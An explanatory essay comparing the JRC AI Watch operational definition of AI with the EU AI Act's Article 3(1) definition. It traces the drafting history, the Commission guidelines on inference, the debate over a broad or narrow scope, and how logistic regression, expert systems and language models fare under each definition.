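In the JRC's 2021 count of about 44,600 AI organisations, one wrongly included firm changes the total by about 0.002%. Many mistakes also cancel out, at least in the EU total, where a firm wrongly counted in Munich offsets one missed in Lyon. The harmful mistakes are those that push the count in the same direction, such as missing Chinese start-ups.

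The legal definition in the EU AI Act applies to one system at a time, so wrongly exempting one bank does not offset wrongly regulating another. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a tool that is not an AI system falls outside much of the Act. A company whose tool is an AI system can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and up to 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

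Wrongly excluding a program from the legal definition can do more harm, however, than wrongly including one. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any duties under the Act, because the duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The maker of a harmless program that is wrongly treated as AI therefore often loses little more than the time it takes to check the rules. But if a program that screens job applicants is wrongly left out, the applicants could lose the protection that the Act was meant to give them.

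### From a list of techniques to a test of inference

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its first definition covered software that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. The list had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021) objected that this "captures about every technique currently known".

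O'Shaughnessy (2022) points out in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that the part about objectives and outputs came from the OECD's 2019 definition. The drafters added "content" to the outputs, which clearly brought in systems that generate text and pictures. The OECD's wording had arguably left these systems out.

In this form, the legal definition was structured much like the AI Watch one, with a general description and a list to make it easier to apply. The two lists called for different evidence, since Annex I concerned how developers had built a system and the AI Watch keywords concern how an organisation describes its work.

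Renda and Engler (2023) report in *What's in a name?* that by February 2023 the Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to limit the definition to systems that "infer" how best to complete a task instead of following step-by-step rules. It also required "elements of autonomy". Renda and Engler thought this might confine the Act to machine learning and similar methods. Parliament was leaning towards the broader definition of NIST, the American standards institute.

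The final Article 3(1) of Regulation 2024/1689 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, and its objectives can be implicit. The text follows the OECD's revised 2023 definition almost word for word. The article doesn't list techniques, but a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that allow inference. It leaves out the third group from Annex I, which included statistical approaches. The recital also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

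The European Commission approved draft guidelines explaining the definition, including the word "infers", on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. It adopted the final version on 29 July. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements, but it is mostly inference that distinguishes AI systems from other software, since nearly every computer program runs on a machine and produces an output. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as a spreadsheet, and very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. They also exclude some systems for mathematical optimisation and systems that use classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly.

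These exclusions are somewhat inconsistent. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, yet their example of an excluded classical heuristic is a chess program that searches possible moves. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The Act's definition of AI has not changed since 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows Article 3(1) unchanged. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems in listed uses and to August 2028 for those in regulated products, as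 European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in an October 2026 update. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover a later step, helping companies decide which AI systems are high-risk, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *AI Act Update* (2026).

The July amendment did, however, give the Act a small taxonomy. Outside bodies have to assess some high-risk systems, and a new Annex XIV contains codes for the types of AI each body is competent to assess. One code covers expert systems, search and optimisation. Separate codes cover machine learning on structured data, sound, text and images, and others are for generative AI and for emerging types such as agentic AI. The AI Watch taxonomy divides the field along partly similar lines, but the recital explaining the codes doesn't mention it.

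### The second edition and the question of influence

The JRC published its second edition, *Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, in October 2021, six months after the Commission's proposal. It added the proposed legal definition to the collection, which now ran to 2021. It kept the taxonomy and keyword method, but briefly described how AI could also be classified by family of algorithm, by the cognitive ability a system reproduces, by its function, or by the industry that uses it. These classifications would suit different studies. A labour economist, for example, might learn more from classifying AI by cognitive ability than by research field.

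The Joint Research Centre said that an operational definition was "still needed" alongside the legal one, to mark the boundaries of what AI Watch measures. That seems right, because using the proposed legal definition would have meant finding out how each of tens of thousands of organisations had built its software.

Tomic and Stimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, also want an operational complement to the Act's definition, which they consider mainly conceptual. Their version is for regulators. It divides AI products into decision models, data and interface design, and identifies nine issues to examine within these. This might help an inspector examining a particular product, but it would be no use for searching a business database.

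The second edition shows that the law influenced the report. There seems to be no public evidence that the report influenced the wording of the Act, though it could have, since the first edition came out fourteen months before the proposal and both came from the Commission.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), a legal paper later revised to cover the Commission's proposal, refers readers to the 2020 report for a fuller collection of definitions but doesn't discuss its taxonomy. The Commission's guidelines cite the OECD and an international standard for their terms, but neither edition of the report. Even a citation in an official background paper would show only that an official had used the review of 55 documents, not that the official had adopted the report's choice among them.

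Most of the resemblance between the two definitions probably comes from shared sources. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They traced most regulatory definitions to the OECD's work and to a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, which presents AI as the study of agents that perceive their environment and act on it. The HLEG definition, with its cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting, belongs to the same tradition. Almost any list of AI techniques would include expert systems and knowledge representation, so their presence in both Annex I and the AI Watch taxonomy is little evidence that the drafters used the taxonomy. Annex I had no entries for computer vision, language processing or robotics, all of which it would probably have included if they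 had.

The JRC's expertise did enter the legal debate through a paper by Fernandez Llorca, Emilia Gómez and colleagues, which compared the Commission, Council and Parliament texts to help lawyers and engineers understand each other's terms. Gómez had co-written the 2020 report. She and her colleagues argued, for instance, that a definition of AI systems that lists "content" among the outputs already covers generative AI. The final Act includes "content", but so did the original proposal, so this doesn't show that their paper had an effect either.

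### How broad should the legal definition be?

The best-known objections to a broad definition of AI concern the 2021 proposal, not the AI Watch report. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), based on his evidence to German and French parliamentary committees, Glauner argued that the proposal would classify almost all software as AI. He gave the example of a program that calculates a mean, which would count as AI because Annex I included statistical approaches. He preferred to adapt existing rules for particular uses, such as those for medical devices.

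Glauner was right about the wording. The Commission in effect conceded the example, as its guidelines now exclude software that calculates a population average from a survey. His conclusion that every company using software would face unforeseeable risks is much weaker. Renda and Engler point out that the Commission expected fewer than 10% of AI systems to count as high-risk, and a program that averages sales figures would not be among them.

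Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, was more worried about a narrow definition. She argued this in *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, a March 2022 essay in *Wired*. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* quotes her criticism of calls to cover only "complex" machine learning or whatever people ordinarily consider intelligent. She thought such a narrow definition could leave systems without oversight. According to the school, she also opposed too broad a definition and warned about rules that push companies and governments towards "the second-best system".

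A British case supports her concern about simple software. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, regulators used an algorithm to calculate grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. O'Shaughnessy notes that the algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, yet it raised the same problems of bias and transparency as complex AI, and senior officials resigned over it. He concludes that regulators should start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where a particular kind of complex system causes the harm.

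Renda and Engler also argue that a law covering only machine learning would invite avoidance, because developers can often translate a finished model into step-by-step code and claim an exemption. A narrow law might also lead companies to choose a less accurate method just to avoid regulation. Renda and Engler recommended a broad definition like the OECD's, with a new AI Office and each industry's regulators deciding which techniques count as high-risk in which settings. This approach depends heavily on how well those bodies do their work, and Renda and Engler admit that keeping the member states in agreement would need careful thought, but it gives the hard decisions to people who know the industry.

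Schuett would avoid the problem by not using "AI" to set a law's scope. Legislators would instead name the technique, application or capability that creates the risk they want to reduce, such as reinforcement learning, facial recognition or moving physical objects. Renda and Engler reply, in effect, that the EU cannot legally regulate something without defining it, but Schuett's law would still define these narrower things. The Act falls somewhere between the two positions because it uses "AI system" as an outer boundary and then attaches most duties to particular uses.

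Schuett bases his advice on six requirements for legal definitions, drawn from EU and American law and from good legislative practice. The table gives his verdicts on existing definitions of AI, and the last column applies the same requirements to the AI Watch definition as if it were a law.

| Requirement | Existing definitions, according to Schuett | AI Watch taxonomy and keywords |
|---|---|---|
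| Leaves out what needs no regulation | No | No: includes ethics research and robots without AI |
| Includes what needs regulation | No | No: a company can avoid the keywords |
| Precise | No | Mostly, once it is clear which keywords are intrinsic |
| Understandable | Debatable | Debatable: looking up a word is easy, but few people know "swarm intelligence" |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes: a text search is quick and cheap |
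| Flexible | Yes | No: a fixed list misses new terms |

The AI Watch definition does best on precision and practicability, where Schuett finds most definitions vague or doubtful. It fails on flexibility, the only requirement he thinks most definitions clearly meet. None of this counts against the report, because it was not written as a draft law.

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues asked what AI researchers mean by "AI". They surveyed 98 researchers in May 2019 and another 86 that July, recruiting mostly through mailing lists, and analysed 40 policy documents. In the first survey, 93% agreed that the voice assistant Siri is AI, 80% that automated licence-plate readers are, 60% that the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner is, and none that binoculars are.

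In the second survey, about two thirds of the researchers preferred definitions based on reasoning or acting well over definitions that compare machines with people. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared machines with people, and 15 of the 40 documents gave no definition. Krafft and colleagues fear that this comparison draws attention to imagined future machines and away from systems already in use. In an earlier study, some members of the same team had found that city employees did not consider licence-plate readers to be AI, so a law on "AI" might never have reached the people running the readers.

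"Defining AI in Policy versus Practice" recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, and the EU has since adopted its successor. To confirm that policy documents compare AI with people more often than researchers do, one check in the paper was a count of definitions that contain the word "human". This keyword search would misclassify the OECD definition, which mentions "human-defined objectives" but doesn't compare AI with people.

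### Three systems under both definitions

| System | AI Watch keywords (2020) | April 2021 proposal | Article 3(1) with the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Not by name alone | AI | Probably not AI |
| Hand-written expert system | Probably AI | AI | Usually AI |
| Large language model | Not by name alone | AI | AI |

**Logistic regression** is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A bank might use it to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will fail to repay:

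$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Here the *x* values are facts about the applicant, such as income and existing debts, and the *b* values are weights that the software fits to the records of past borrowers. The 2020 keyword list doesn't include "logistic regression", so this term alone would not make the bank a player. The bank could well count as one if it called its model "machine learning", which the JRC used as a search term.

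The law is less clear than it looks in the table. The software learns its weights from data, which fits the recital's description of machine learning. But the guidelines list logistic regression among the well-established methods that don't go beyond "basic data processing". That passage is about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, so a lawyer could argue it doesn't cover software a bank uses to judge its customers. The guidelines' first example of machine learning, a spam filter trained on emails people have labelled, could itself be a logistic regression.

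They also suggest that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing. Schuett quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", and the Commission has come close to making this a legal test. The age of a method has little to do with its risks. The Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, and an applicant whom the bank refuses needs an explanation just as much whether the method dates from the 1950s or from last year. Of the three systems, a mistake about this one seems most likely to matter.

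A hand-written expert system contains rules that specialists supplied. A medical system might combine a rule linking certain symptoms to an infection with a rule linking that infection to a test, and so recommend the test for a patient. "Expert system" is on the AI Watch list and is probably an intrinsic term, since people rarely use it for anything else. A hospital that described its system only as "decision rules for doctors" would probably not count.

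Under the Act, such a system is usually AI, because it draws conclusions from encoded knowledge. The guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. But the recital excludes systems based only on rules that people have defined to carry out operations automatically, and the guidelines elsewhere mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Act seems intended to cover systems that combine rules to reach a new conclusion, but not those that simply execute them, as a payroll program does when it deducts tax. Competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a program with a dozen rules is AI under the Act.

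A large language model is the easiest case to classify under the legal definition. The guidelines give language models as an example of systems that learn from unlabelled data, and mention the technology behind ChatGPT when discussing generated content. The 2020 keyword list fits this case least well because it doesn't include the term "large language model".

The legal difficulty is that the Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but the guidelines do not address the distinction between them. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and that a system is a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On this view, an AI legal assistant is a system, and the language model inside it may come from another company.

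The boundary between a model and what is built on it can decide who is responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat over obscene material because it found that their additions, not the underlying model, had elicited the material. AI Watch does not need this boundary, because it counts both the company that trains the model and the firm that builds the legal assistant as players if their descriptions contain the relevant keywords.
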